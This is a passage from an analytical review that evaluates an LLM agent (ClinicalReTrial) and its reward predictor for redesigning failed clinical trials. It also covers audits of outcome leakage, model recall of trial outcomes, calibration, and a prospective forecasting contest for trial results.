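The published results also cast doubt on how the safety check handled this trial. The check rejected the kidney exclusion partly because the adverse events included heart attacks. But Garber and colleagues found heart disorders in 3% and 5% of the two liraglutide groups and in 6% of the glimepiride group. The clear difference was in nausea, which affected 29% and 31% of people on liraglutide and 9% of those on glimepiride. In a large trial of middle-aged people with diabetes, some will have heart attacks whatever drug they take,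 so a list of adverse events shows which ones the drug might have caused only if it also compares the groups.

### Mapracorat: the closest match

Among the eight trials, the agent's edits most closely matched the sponsor's changes in the mapracorat trial. The agent and the sponsor both deleted the waiting rule and required a minimum level of inflammation after surgery. The failed trial stopped at 177 participants, according to its registry entry, *Mapracorat Ophthalmic Suspension, 3% for the Treatment of Ocular Inflammation*. The rerun began in June 2012 and finished a year later with 369 participants, according to *Mapracorat Ophthalmic Suspension, 3% for the Treatment of Ocular Inflammation and Pain*.

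Bausch & Lomb completed another phase 3 trial of mapracorat that also required participants to be willing to wait for cataract surgery, according to the entry for *Mapracorat Ophthalmic Suspension for the Treatment of Ocular Inflammation Following Cataract Surgery*. A mapracorat trial with a similar rule could evidently recruit enough participants. Xing and colleagues call the waiting rule the primary barrier in the first trial, and deleting it may still have helped, since a rule can slow recruitment without making it impossible. But the sponsor changed several criteria at once, and the number or quality of the hospitals may have changed too, so we can't tell from one pair of trials how much each change mattered.

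The sponsor solved its enrolment problem in the rerun, but completing the trial doesn't establish whether mapracorat reduced inflammation.

### Stannsoporfin and brivaracetam: low rewards for the sponsors' fixes

The agent proposed eleven edits to the stannsoporfin trial. The predictor gave its highest reward to an edit that admitted newborns who were taking drugs that prolong the QT interval. Prolonging this interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover electrically, can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The two edits closest to the sponsor's fix ranked seventh and last.

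Chance alone could produce a ranking this poor, since a random ordering of the eleven edits would put both sponsor-like edits in seventh place or lower about 18% of the time. So the ranking doesn't prove that the predictor is worse than guessing on this trial, but it gives no evidence that the predictor is better. The top choice is worrying for a different reason, which is that a score for enrolment or efficacy leaves out harm to the heart. A rise in either score would be a poor reason to expose newborns to more of that harm.

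In the brivaracetam pair, the predictor's results match the sponsor's decision on one change but not on another. The failed trial tested whether brivaracetam could control seizures on its own. Participants tapered off their existing epilepsy drugs while taking 50 or 100 mg of brivaracetam a day, and investigators counted how many had to leave the trial within 112 days. To succeed, the trial needed an exit rate below a fixed 72.2%, a benchmark from historical data rather than a control group in the same trial.

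The sponsor's later trial instead kept participants on a stable dose of one or two existing drugs and added either brivaracetam or a placebo. The doses were higher, at 100 and 200 mg. The trial measured how much seizure frequency fell over 12 weeks. Participants had to have had at least eight seizures during an eight-week period beforehand, with at least two in each half.

All three of the agent's dose edits dropped the 50 mg group and raised the dose to between 100 and 200 mg. The best had a reward of +0.072. The agent also proposed requiring at least four focal seizures (seizures that start in one part of the brain) a month, about the same as the sponsor's minimum. The predictor gave this edit +0.001 and ranked it last of seven.

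The sponsor had a good statistical reason for this minimum, because a 12-week trial can barely detect an improvement in someone who has one seizure every two months. The predictor's score may not have reflected this benefit because of how the predictor converts protocols into numbers. Rewriting the dose can change all the numbers that represent it, whereas adding even an important criterion to a long list may barely change the numbers for that list.

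None of the agent's seven edits let participants keep their existing drugs, the change that Xing and colleagues consider decisive. The agent criticised the historical benchmark and suggested a control group within the trial, with a fall in seizure frequency as the endpoint. The safety check rejected those edits, so they never reached the predictor.

### Dexmedetomidine: the right diagnosis and the wrong edit

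The dexmedetomidine pair is the closest of the four in the table to a true rerun, because the sponsor tested the same drug in the same kind of patient with the same endpoint. In the first trial, 95 people received a nasal spray after bunion surgery. One group got 35 micrograms of the drug per dose, another got 50 and the third got a placebo. The primary endpoint, SPID48, adds up the change in each person's pain over 48 hours. The sponsor stopped the trial after an interim analysis found no sign that the drug worked.

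For the second trial, the sponsor dropped the 35-microgram group and enrolled 168 people in the remaining two. That raised the average group from about 32 people to 84. To see why this matters, take a drug whose true effect on pain is d standard deviations, tested in two groups of n people. Its chance of a statistically significant result is roughly

power ≈ Φ(d√(n/2) − 1.96)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose, as an invented value, that d is 0.45. With 32 people in each group, the trial has about a 43% chance of detecting the effect. With 84, the chance is about 83%. The drug hasn't changed at all.

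In its analysis, the agent correctly identified the small sample as the main cause of failure and recommended 100 participants. With three groups, that would raise the chance of success in this example only from 43% to 45%. With 100 participants in two groups, the chance would be 61%, still well short of what the sponsor's design achieved. The agent could not apply its recommendation, however, because it has no action for changing the sample size.

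The agent dropped the lower dose in three of its four dose edits, but each time it also added a larger first dose, shortened the dosing interval from six hours to four, or replaced separate doses with a continuous infusion. The best of these edits scored +0.038.

Replacing the endpoint, SPID48, received the highest reward, +0.055. The agent had called SPID48 appropriate in its diagnosis, but its top edit in every run replaced it. The substitutes were the same pain measure over 24 hours instead of 48, that 24-hour measure combined with a shorter one, and combinations of pain and patient satisfaction. An effect might be easier to show on some of these, but they would make the second trial harder to compare with the first, and a drug that relieves pain for one day may not do so for two.

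Xing and colleagues also criticise the agent for keeping a phase in which patients could take the drug as needed for up to three more days. The sponsor removed this phase, and the researchers argue that it had diluted the result. Their argument is hard to follow, because doses taken after the first 48 hours can't affect a measurement of pain during those 48 hours. Removing the phase probably made the trial shorter and simpler, but it doesn't explain why the second trial succeeded after the first failed.

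An earlier version of the paper describes the same pair differently. In that version, the agent keeps SPID48 and both doses, and the researchers count both decisions as matches because they say the sponsor also kept both doses. In the later version, the sponsor drops one dose, which fits its move from three groups to two. Some of the agreement reported in the earlier version therefore rested on an error about what the sponsor had done.

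In the earlier version, the agent also adds three entry requirements: a high score on a questionnaire about pain sensitivity, a minimum blood level of the protein BDNF, and a particular gene variant. Xing and colleagues estimate that the questionnaire rule would exclude 80% to 85% of candidates and the protein rule 80%. If the two were unrelated, only 3% or 4% of candidates would satisfy both. The safety check rejected the genetic requirement for lack of evidence but accepted the other two, which would have left far fewer candidates for a trial that needed more patients.

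### Whether the sign of a reward tracks expert judgement

Xing and colleagues claim that the sign of the reward separates edits that agree with the experts from edits that oppose them. If this were true, a sponsor could ignore small differences between scores and discard every edit with a negative reward.

One of the mapracorat edits supports the claim. The agent proposed admitting only people with a pain score above 2 at screening, while the sponsor did the opposite and excluded people with more than mild pain or inflammation at that point. The agent's edit received a negative reward.

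The other edits don't fit so well:

- Replacing SPID48 in the dexmedetomidine trial opposed the sponsor's decision to keep it, but earned +0.055, the highest reward for that trial.
- Admitting newborns on QT-prolonging drugs was not the sponsor's fix for the stannsoporfin trial, but it earned the highest reward of eleven edits.
- Excluding people with serious eye conditions from the mapracorat trial earned a negative reward, although the sponsor added an exclusion for active disease of the outer eye.

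The brivaracetam seizure minimum technically supports the claim because its reward is positive, but the reward is only +0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. That is too small to base a decision on, and a small change in wording could plausibly turn it negative.

Positive rewards are also easy to get, because the agent writes several versions of each edit and the rewards in the dexmedetomidine comparison are those of the highest-ranked version. If rewards were random, with each version having an even and independent chance of a positive or negative one, the best of four versions would still be positive 15 times out of 16. Real versions resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but choosing the highest-ranked version still makes a positive reward more likely. A fair test of the claim would include every version of every edit, even those the agent discarded.

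### Four places where the agent went wrong

The agent's edits differ from the sponsors' changes for several reasons, which call for different fixes. The simplest case is a change the agent cannot make, such as enlarging the dexmedetomidine trial. A programmer could add that action, but the predictor would then have to evaluate the new sample size correctly, which is a harder problem.

In other trials, the agent could have made the sponsor's change but never proposed it. An eligibility criterion can require participants to be on stable epilepsy drugs, which would have covered much of the brivaracetam fix. A criterion can also specify the operation, which is what the sponsor changed in the EXPAREL trial. Patients had bled after operations on the lower abdomen, where surgeons injected the drug between the muscle layers of the abdominal wall, so the sponsor switched to patients having their tonsils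 removed. The agent kept the abdominal operations and tried to exclude people who were likely to bleed, such as those taking anticoagulants. A stronger language model might well propose changing the operation.

The safety check wrongly blocked the control group for brivaracetam, which the sponsor used successfully. It also wrongly passed a new endpoint for dexmedetomidine that contradicted the agent's own analysis, and a stannsoporfin edit that let in babies on QT-prolonging drugs. It did correctly keep the asthma exclusion in the labetalol trial.

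The predictor's rankings are the most serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on Δp. In the stannsoporfin and brivaracetam trials, the agent proposed an edit close to the sponsor's fix and the edit passed the safety check, but the predictor ranked it at or near the bottom. A better language model would not help here, because even if it wrote an excellent criterion, the predictor would still give that criterion a reward near zero. The model might even make matters worse by finding more edits that the predictor overrates.

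### Where the matches came from

Xing and colleagues mark four clean matches in their latest comparisons for brivaracetam, dexmedetomidine and EXPAREL. The agent's instructions explain three of them. The agent is prompted to lower the dose after a safety failure and raise it after an efficacy failure, and it halved the dose of EXPAREL and raised the dose of brivaracetam. It is also prompted to favour a study of safety and drug levels after a safety failure, and it proposed one for EXPAREL.

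These rules may be sensible, and the sponsors' decisions support them somewhat, but the agent would have followed them whether or not they suited the trial. For the dexmedetomidine trial, the agent proposed larger first doses, more frequent doses and a more feasible endpoint, all of which were suggested in the same instructions. The sponsor used none of these changes.

The fourth match is that the agent kept the drug, dexmedetomidine, and its delivery through the nose. This is unsurprising, because the system is designed to edit a protocol for a given drug. The researchers label this match "critical" because the rerun was meant to give the same drug a fair test.

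The mapracorat matches are more concerning because the examples in the agent's published prompts include both of the edits that matched the sponsor's: deleting the waiting rule and adding a minimum inflammation grade of 2, measured within seven days of enrolment. The agent's edit to the mapracorat trial has the same grade and the same seven days, and the sponsor's rerun also required grade 2. If these examples were in the prompts when the agent worked on this trial, the agent had already been given both matching edits.

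The sponsors' changes may also have been in the language model's training data. The mapracorat rerun finished in 2013, more than a decade before OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini, and its record is public. ClinicalReTrial limits its PubMed searches by date so that they don't retrieve the trial's outcome, but this doesn't affect what the model learned in training. If the model memorized the second protocol, the agent could reproduce it without working out why the first one failed.

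A similar problem could affect the predictor. If its training data included both trials in a pair, the failed protocol would have been labelled a failure and a similar protocol for the same drug a success. Any edit that made the failed protocol more like the successful one might then raise the score. That would look like good judgement on these eight pairs, but it wouldn't help with a trial that nobody has rerun yet.

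### What eight successful reruns can show

The researchers chose the pairs themselves, partly because the reasons for the sponsors' changes were easy to interpret, and included only reruns that succeeded. This makes the case studies clear, but without failed reruns for comparison, they can't show whether an edit works.

Suppose that sponsors rerun 200 failed trials. In 100 of them, they delete an entry rule that seemed to slow enrolment, and in the rest they keep it. Forty trials in each group succeed, so deleting the rule makes no difference. But someone who picks eight successes from the first group will see only trials that succeeded after the sponsor deleted the rule. An agent that always deletes such rules will agree with the experts in all eight.

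Some reruns would succeed without any changes. In the dexmedetomidine example above, the original design had a 43% chance of detecting a real effect. A sponsor who repeated it with only a small edit would often have got a positive result and might have credited the edit. Sponsors also make changes for reasons largely unrelated to the failure, such as cost or a new plan for the drug. Their choices are informed guesses, and a later success doesn't mean that each one was correct.

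Success also meant different things in different pairs. The second dexmedetomidine trial was a larger test of the same drug on the same endpoint, so its success is evidence about why the first one failed. The brivaracetam rerun showed that the drug could help when added to other treatment. The original trial had tested it alone, and whether it works better that way than the first result suggested is still open. The original EXPAREL trial was a phase 4 trial of a drug already on the market, and was meant to show that patients would need fewer opioids after abdominal surgery. The rerun measured drug levels in 12 people having their tonsils out, so it could meet all its aims without providing any evidence about opioid use after abdominal surgery.

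A more direct test would give the predictor the sponsor's two protocols, without the agent's edits, and count how often it scores the successful one higher. Eight correct answers out of eight would be impressive, since a predictor that guessed would get that result about once in 256 attempts. Six or more would be much less impressive, because guessing would achieve that about 14% of the time. The liraglutide pair should be left out of the count because its first trial met its endpoint. The test would also need reruns that failed again, because otherwise a predictor could get a perfect score by always preferring the later protocol.

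## An audit of trial forecasts: leaked outcomes, remembered trials and calibration

The eight reruns suggested two possible reasons a predictor might do well, but were too few to confirm or rule out either. Its inputs may contain the outcome, or, if it is a language model, its training data may have described the trial. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured both effects on 675 phase 3 cancer trials. The results show how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from the trial's design, which is the only part an agent can change. They can't show whether any edit would have helped, because nobody redesigned these trials.

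### What the models had to predict

Fezzi began with 2,366 phase 3 cancer trials that had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Of these, 1,932 had finished as planned and 434 had stopped early. The test set is the 675 trials that started after 2015, and 75.4% of them finished as planned.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash each estimated every test trial's probability of completion. The prompt included the disease, treatments, endpoints, number of patients, type of sponsor and eligibility criteria, but not the trial's title or registry number. For comparison, Fezzi trained a gradient-boosted tree model on the 1,691 trials that had started by 2015. ClinicalReTrial's classifiers use the same kind of algorithm.

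Completion is a weak proxy for success, because a high forecast of completion mostly means that patients will keep enrolling and the sponsor will keep funding the trial. Of the 434 trials that stopped early, only 15.7% had lack of efficacy or futility (a low chance of showing a benefit if the trial continued) as the recorded reason. Safety accounted for 8.3%, recruitment for 28.1%, and business, funding or administrative reasons for 16.6%. The rest had another reason or none on record.

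### How the enrolment field gives away the outcome

The registry's enrolment field starts as the number of patients the sponsor hopes to recruit and is replaced after the trial ends by the number who joined. If a sponsor plans for 400 patients and stops at 190, anyone who downloads the record later will see only the 190 and may mistake it for part of the design.

ClinicalTrials.gov keeps earlier versions of each record, so Fezzi could recover the original enrollment plans. The median completed trial had enrolled 102% of its planned number, and the median stopped trial had enrolled 47%. The table shows how well each version of the enrollment field separates completed trials from stopped ones.

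| Ranking the trials by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Planned enrolment | 0.455 |
| Actual enrolment | 0.659 |
| Actual enrolment divided by planned | 0.755 |
| Tree model with all fields | 0.716 |
| Tree model without enrolment | 0.556 |
| Tree model with planned enrolment | 0.566 |

A simple ratio of two numbers ranked the trials better than the trained tree model did. Planned enrolment, the only figure a sponsor has when writing a protocol, did not rank them clearly better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.405 to 0.507). About three quarters of the tree model's skill above chance came from a field that can't be filled in until the trial ends.

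This kind of leakage would inflate the test results and could also mislead a redesign tool. The tree learns that low enrollment goes with stopped trials, which is true of final counts, but a new protocol gives only the planned enrollment. An agent that could edit the sample size might therefore raise the score by changing 300 to 600, even though trials with larger planned enrollment were no more likely to be completed in Fezzi's data.

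The LLMs depended much less on the enrolment field. Removing it lowered their AUCs by 0.024 to 0.051. Fezzi also gave them each record as the sponsor first registered it, again without enrolment, and the AUCs changed by no more than 0.014. Other changes to the records after registration therefore gave these models little information about the outcome.

### Whether ClinicalReTrial's predictor has this leak

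The data that Xing and colleagues used probably doesn't include enrolment numbers. Chen and colleagues list actual or expected enrolment among the features in TrialBench, but the benchmark has a separate table for each prediction task. In a public copy, the failure-reason table has 20,769 trials, the same number that Xing and colleagues used, and no enrolment column. The approval table does have an enrolment column, so anyone training an approval predictor on it should first find out whether the numbers are planned or final.

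A patient count also doesn't fit any of the inputs that Xing and colleagues list. Their 29 simple facts are 18 categorical values, two age limits and nine yes-or-no indicators. The only contrary evidence is their statement that the system processes "enrollment characteristics". This may just mean age limits and similar rules, but confirming that would require checking the code that builds the inputs.

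The failure-reason table could contain subtler leaks. Some of its columns record whether the sponsor offers to share documents such as the study protocol and the statistical analysis plan, and sponsors can update these statements after a trial ends. Fezzi's prompts did not include these columns.

Fezzi's results also suggest that training on other trials of the same drug can raise a predictor's score. A simple text model had an AUC of 0.597 when Fezzi kept all trials from a drug programme together in either the training set or the test set, and 0.667 when Fezzi split the trials at random. The random split let the model learn from one trial of a drug and then predict another, which is no help with a drug that has no earlier trials.

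### Models that recall the trial

To test recall, Fezzi gave the LLMs the design of each trial, without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised it. The yes-or-no answers were useless, because every model answered yes for at least 89% of the trials. Fezzi also asked for the eight-digit registry number, which is practically impossible to guess from a design. Claude gave the exact number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%.

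The models often recalled the outcome too. When a model gave a definite outcome, it was right 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. When the models were wrong, they tended to recall failure. Of the trials that Claude recalled as terminated, 30% had run to completion, compared with 53% for DeepSeek.

In another test, Fezzi gave the models only a trial's registry number and title and invited them to use whatever they remembered. Each model's AUC was within 0.016 of its AUC when given the full design without enrolment. Claude, for example, scored 0.887 with the number and title, compared with 0.899 with the design.

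An LLM can forecast old trials almost as well without seeing most of the information that a redesign agent edits, such as eligibility criteria, doses and endpoints. Its accuracy on those trials is therefore poor evidence that it can score redesigns. An edit might even raise the forecast just by making a failed trial harder for the model to recognise.

The models may also be forecasting from the title, which usually names the disease and the drug. A well-informed oncologist could make a decent forecast from those. On the 178 trials whose registry number no model returned, the AUCs without enrolment still ranged from 0.657 for DeepSeek to 0.819 for Claude. Memory may explain some of that performance too, since a model can have read about a trial without being able to reproduce its number.

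This concern applies more to GPT-4o-mini, which writes ClinicalReTrial's edits, than to the predictor, which is not a chatbot and cannot look back on a trial's history in this way. Fezzi did not test GPT-4o-mini, and as a small model from 2024 it may recall fewer trials than the four models in the audit. But those models' high recall rates make it harder to dismiss the possibility that the agent had, in effect, seen the sponsors' successful protocols.

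### Why the date of posted results doesn't expose memory

Researchers often test for memory by comparing a model's accuracy on older and newer cases. They reason that if it stays accurate on the newest trials, it can't be relying on memory. Fezzi made this comparison by grouping the 675 trials by whether their results appeared on the registry in 2022 or earlier, in 2023 or 2024, or from 2025 on.

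Without enrolment, Claude's AUC was 0.915 for the oldest group of trials and 0.886 for the newest. The tree model can't have read about any of the trials, and its AUC fell from 0.789 to 0.550 with all its fields. On their own, these figures could suggest that the newest trials were harder to predict and that Claude predicted them through skill.

That conclusion would be wrong, because the models had already been exposed to the newest group. All 675 trials had finished collecting their main data by 16 December 2025, months before Claude's training cutoff, the date its training data end. News of a trial's fate can also appear long before its results do. Claude gave the exact registry number for 66% of the trials in the newest group, about the same share as in the oldest.

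The tree's decline had a different cause, which was that actual enrolment no longer revealed the outcome in the newest trials. In the oldest group, the median stopped trial had enrolled 63 patients and the median completed trial 311, so a low count suggested that a trial had stopped. In the newest group, the stopped trials had run for longer and enrolled a median of 358 patients, against 228.5 for the completed ones. Ranking trials by actual enrolment gave an AUC of 0.739 in the oldest group and 0.490 in the newest. The tree's scores therefore don't measure how hard the newest trials were to forecast.

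### Trials that ended after the models' training

A fairer test uses trials whose outcomes came after the models' training. Fezzi found 136 other cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or terminated on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff. The models were given the last version of each record before the status changed, with the enrolment data removed.

| Forecaster | AUC on the 675 trials, without enrolment | AUC on the 136 later trials |
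|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Tree model | 0.556 | 0.566 |

All four LLMs did much worse on the later trials. Only 35 of these 136 trials had stopped early, so the estimates are rough. The 95% interval is 0.636 to 0.804 for Claude and 0.546 to 0.743 for GPT-5.5, while the intervals for Gemini and DeepSeek include 0.5, the score for guessing. Claude, the best LLM, led the tree by 0.156, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.305, so it may not have beaten this simple model, which was barely better than chance.

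The drop may have occurred because the LLMs could no longer rely on remembered outcomes, or because the later trials were harder to forecast. The tree scored about the same on both sets, but this is only weak evidence that they were equally hard, because the tree had little skill on either.

The models also knew some of the later trials. Sponsors can be slow to update the registry, and 27 of the 136 trials had finished collecting their main data before 2024. Two thirds of the 136 had ended before Claude's cutoff of June 2026. Fezzi repeated the test on 83 trials with more recent completion dates, and the models ranked in the same order.

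Only 43 of the trials ended on or after 1 July 2026, after every published cutoff (DeepSeek doesn't publish one). On these trials, Claude had an AUC of 0.824 and the other models scored between 0.52 and 0.63. But only nine of the 43 had stopped early, and moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.11. One of the nine stopped because of an interim analysis. The stated reasons for the others were funding, recruitment, drug supply or the sponsor's decisions, which may be hard to predict from a protocol.

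### Comparing models with different cutoffs

The cutoffs also make it possible to test whether Claude beat GPT-5.5 because it had memorized more outcomes. Of the 136 trials, 93 ended between December 2025 and June 2026, when Claude's training data could have included the outcome and GPT-5.5's could not. The other 43 ended later, so neither model's training data could have included their outcomes. If memorization explained Claude's lead, the lead should be larger on the 93 trials than on the 43.

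Fezzi found the opposite, with Claude leading by 0.010 on the 93 trials and by 0.237 on the 43. The difference is −0.227 (95% interval −0.447 to −0.042). Two similar comparisons involving Gemini differed in the same direction, but their intervals included zero.

Memory therefore doesn't seem to explain why some models forecast better than others, but the evidence is thin because all three comparisons rely on the same nine stopped trials. There is also no obvious reason for Claude's lead to grow so much on the latest trials, so part of the difference is probably noise. Training data tend to contain little about the last few months before a cutoff, so Claude's may include few of the 93 outcomes. The comparison doesn't show how much memory helped all the models on the original 675 trials, where the recall tests suggest it could have helped a lot.

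### How good the probabilities were

Fezzi also measured calibration on the 675 trials. The benchmark is a constant forecast of 84.2%, the completion rate among the older trials, and scores 0.193.

| Forecaster | Brier score, full record | After Platt scaling | Brier score, without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant forecast | 0.193 | – | 0.193 |
| Tree model | 0.159 | 0.155 | 0.197 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
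| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.142 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 | 0.258 |

Without the leaked field, the tree's probabilities were slightly worse than giving every trial the same probability. DeepSeek did worse than the constant forecast even with the leak, although its AUC of 0.767 on the full record was higher than the tree's. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. A forecast of 0 for a trial that finishes receives the maximum penalty of 1 before averaging, while a forecast of 84.2% would receive only 0.025.

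Platt scaling is a standard repair. It fits a curve that converts each forecast p into a new probability p′, based on how earlier forecasts turned out:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·ln(p/(1 − p))))

Here a moves all the forecasts up or down, and b makes them more or less extreme. Fezzi chose a and b using half the trials and applied the curve to the other half, then swapped the halves, so each forecast was corrected using only other trials. This lowered DeepSeek's score to 0.148, better than the constant.

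The correction would also change a predicted gain. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a redesign raises a forecast from 70% to 78% and the fitted values are a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The corrected forecasts are about 77% and 81%, so the gain shrinks from 8 points to about 3.5. A tool that reports Δp from uncorrected scores may misstate the size of the gain, even if it ranks the two protocols correctly.

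An LLM's forecast is also an unreliable reward because it can change when the prompt stays the same. Fezzi sent the same prompts six times for 150 of the trials. A typical forecast varied by about 2 percentage points from run to run, enough to obscure many of the small rewards in the ClinicalReTrial case studies. DeepSeek's forecast jumped between 0 and 100 for 21% of the trials, so an agent could record a gain of 100 points without changing the input. ClinicalReTrial avoids this problem because its trained classifiers always give the same score for the same input.

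The Brier scores also depend on what counts as failure. When Fezzi counted only trials stopped for lack of efficacy or futility as failures and excluded other stopped trials, 94.1% of the remaining 541 test trials had been completed. A constant forecast then scored 0.057, and every LLM did worse until Platt scaling lowered their scores to between 0.041 and 0.055. All these figures come from trials that the models may have remembered. Fezzi reports only AUCs for the 136 later trials, so it is unknown whether the probabilities would be as accurate for unfamiliar trials.

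### Earlier measurements of calibration

Fezzi knows of nobody who had previously checked the calibration of trial forecasts with Brier scores or reliability curves. A 2024 paper by Lu, Chen and colleagues on uncertainty in approval prediction came nearest, but according to Fezzi it used only ranking measures and F1. Studies in this field rarely report calibration, but some do.

*J&J Go/No-Go*, a student poster by Sierra, Potdar and colleagues, reports a Brier score of 0.184 for a model that predicts phase 3 success from phase 2 data. In its data set, 44% of the trials succeeded, so a constant forecast of 44% would score about 0.246. The improvement is respectable, but the data set has only 93 trials.

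A more informative exception is a study of human forecasters, *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022). Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of newly registered trials to forecast their own results. They received 740 replies, from about one in six of those invited, and waited for the outcomes.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
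|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result on the primary outcome | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Closing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three events. On the primary outcome, they had a fair idea of which trials were more promising (AUC 0.76), but their Brier score was no better than answering 50% every time. Their AUC comes from only 104 trials and isn't directly comparable with Claude's 0.722, because the investigators forecast a positive result and Claude forecast completion. However, the investigators made their forecasts before the results existed, and a positive result is much closer than completion to what a sponsor means by success.

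## Forecasts recorded before the results were known

Benjamin and colleagues surveyed investigators whose trials had only just begun, so the investigators couldn't have remembered the results. An AI system's forecast can meet the same standard if someone records it before the result exists. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, call this prospective validation and distinguish it from tests on past data. Several groups say they have done it for clinical trials. Most are companies promoting their own predictors, but the most carefully described project comes from a university and is open to anyone.

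### CT Open: questions about named endpoints

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting contest run mainly by researchers at the University of California San Diego. Trial registrations list treatment groups and endpoints before a trial starts, so the organisers can write questions about the trial without seeing its results. Each question names a randomised drug trial, one of its endpoints and usually the groups to compare.

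About three quarters are "Superiority" questions, which ask whether the treatment did statistically significantly better than the comparator. "Endpoint" questions ask whether the trial met an endpoint, or whether at least one group did. "Comparative Effect" questions have three possible answers: one group did significantly worse, the other did, or there was no significant difference. One of these asks whether a new pneumococcal vaccine causes more side effects within five days than an older one. (The answer was no significant difference.)

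Many of the questions are about endpoints that don't determine whether a trial succeeds. In the most recent set, from summer 2025, only 34% were about primary endpoints.

Entrants submit their forecasts before a three-month window opens. The deadline for the first live round, Summer Open 2026, was 31 May. When the window closes, the organisers score only the trials whose first public results appeared during it. Entrants may use any data and any method, including web searches, because the results should not be online when they submit.

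It is hard to confirm that a trial's results were not yet public, because they can appear in a press release or conference abstract years before they reach the registry. Wang and colleagues start with about 10,000 trials and keep the roughly 2,000 for which GPT-5.2 finds any results. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 then search for results published before and after the cutoff date. The researchers exclude a trial if either model finds an earlier result or if neither finds a later one. They search for the remaining trials in another search engine and several databases of papers and preprints. GPT-5 then checks whether each document found is about the same trial and, if so, whether it reports results.

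To check this process, a researcher searched by hand for earlier results from 50 of the surviving trials, reading more than 200 web pages for each. The researcher found none for 49 of them. The lead investigator of the other had posted on LinkedIn a blurry photograph of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results. Wang and colleagues removed that trial and put the accuracy of their search at 98% or more. A sample of 50 is too small to establish that, because one doubtful case is compatible with as many as 11% of the surviving trials having earlier results. But the team also looked up every remaining trial in Embase, a commercial database that includes conference abstracts, and found no earlier results, so a rate that high is unlikely.

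The filter also excludes trials that stop for lack of patients and report nothing, and trials whose reports leave statistical significance unclear. In the two sets released so far, the treatment was superior in 60% to 64% of Superiority questions, and the trial met its target in 75% to 83% of Endpoint questions. Only 43% of the investigators' trials had a significant primary result. Part of this difference may arise because sponsors announce good news sooner, though the trials also differ in other ways.

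### The scores for 2025

The scores published so far come from tests that Wang and colleagues ran themselves after the trial results were public, not from a contest. They built the Winter 2025 and Summer 2025 sets from trials with no public result before 31 January and 31 August 2025 respectively. Because no one recorded the forecasts in advance, the tests are fair only if a model's training data ended before the results came out.

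The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct answers within each category, averaged over the categories. Always giving the most common answer scores 50% on questions with two possible answers and 33% on those with three. The random forest and the neural network are conventional models that Wang and colleagues trained on older trials.

| Questions | Random forest | Neural network | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
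|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority, Winter (470) | 64% | 58% | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Superiority, Summer (662) | 62% | 68% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Endpoint, Winter (80) | 72% | 72% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Endpoint, Summer (146) | 66% | 68% | 59% | 58% | 58% |
| Comparative Effect, Winter (55) | 79% | 75% | 52% | 55% | 55% |
| Comparative Effect, Summer (49) | 46% | 86% | 60% | 64% | 50% |

The Superiority rows deserve the most weight because they have by far the most questions. The language models led narrowly in both seasons. Logistic regression, a very simple predictor, scored 73% in Summer, within a point of GPT-5. It scored only 59% in Winter, so its Summer score may have been partly luck. HINT, the early predictor from Fu and colleagues, scored 62% and 64%.

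On Endpoint questions, the order reversed between seasons. The Winter set had only 14 questions where the answer was no, so getting one of them wrong lowered balanced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. The Comparative Effect scores are barely informative. In Summer, 46 of the 49 answers were "no significant difference", and one of the other two categories contained a single question, so that question determined a third of the score.

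Some Comparative Effect answers may also be wrong. Wang and colleagues told the model that checked them to treat overlapping confidence intervals as evidence of no significant difference, which is a common mistake. For example, if one group's average is 10 (95% interval 8 to 12) and the other's is 13 (11 to 15), the intervals overlap but the difference is significant, with a p-value of about 0.04. A physician who reviewed 100 answers of all types agreed with 99, so the mistake may not have affected many answers.

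The bigger limitation for a redesign tool is how the contest scores answers. Wang and colleagues asked the language models for a probability for each option but report only how often the favoured option was right, so a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. The scores show that the models can separate winning treatments from losing ones fairly well, but not whether a rise in predicted success from 70% to 78% reflects a better real chance of success.

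### Retrieval, search and a model that may have known the answers

Wang and colleagues tried to improve the forecasts by giving the language models about 15 similar completed trials, with their results, for each question. This raised most scores slightly. For o3-mini, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the improvement was statistically significant in only two of the 18 combinations of model, season and question type.

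When retrieval made an answer worse, the retrieved trials were usually relevant, but the model mishandled small differences between them and the trial in question. In one case, Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, found a comparable trial, MARVEL, for a question about the MIRACLE trial, but didn't account for the fact that MIRACLE was enrolling the patients MARVEL had excluded. This weakness is serious for redesign because an agent that edits eligibility criteria needs a predictor that can predict how such differences affect the result.

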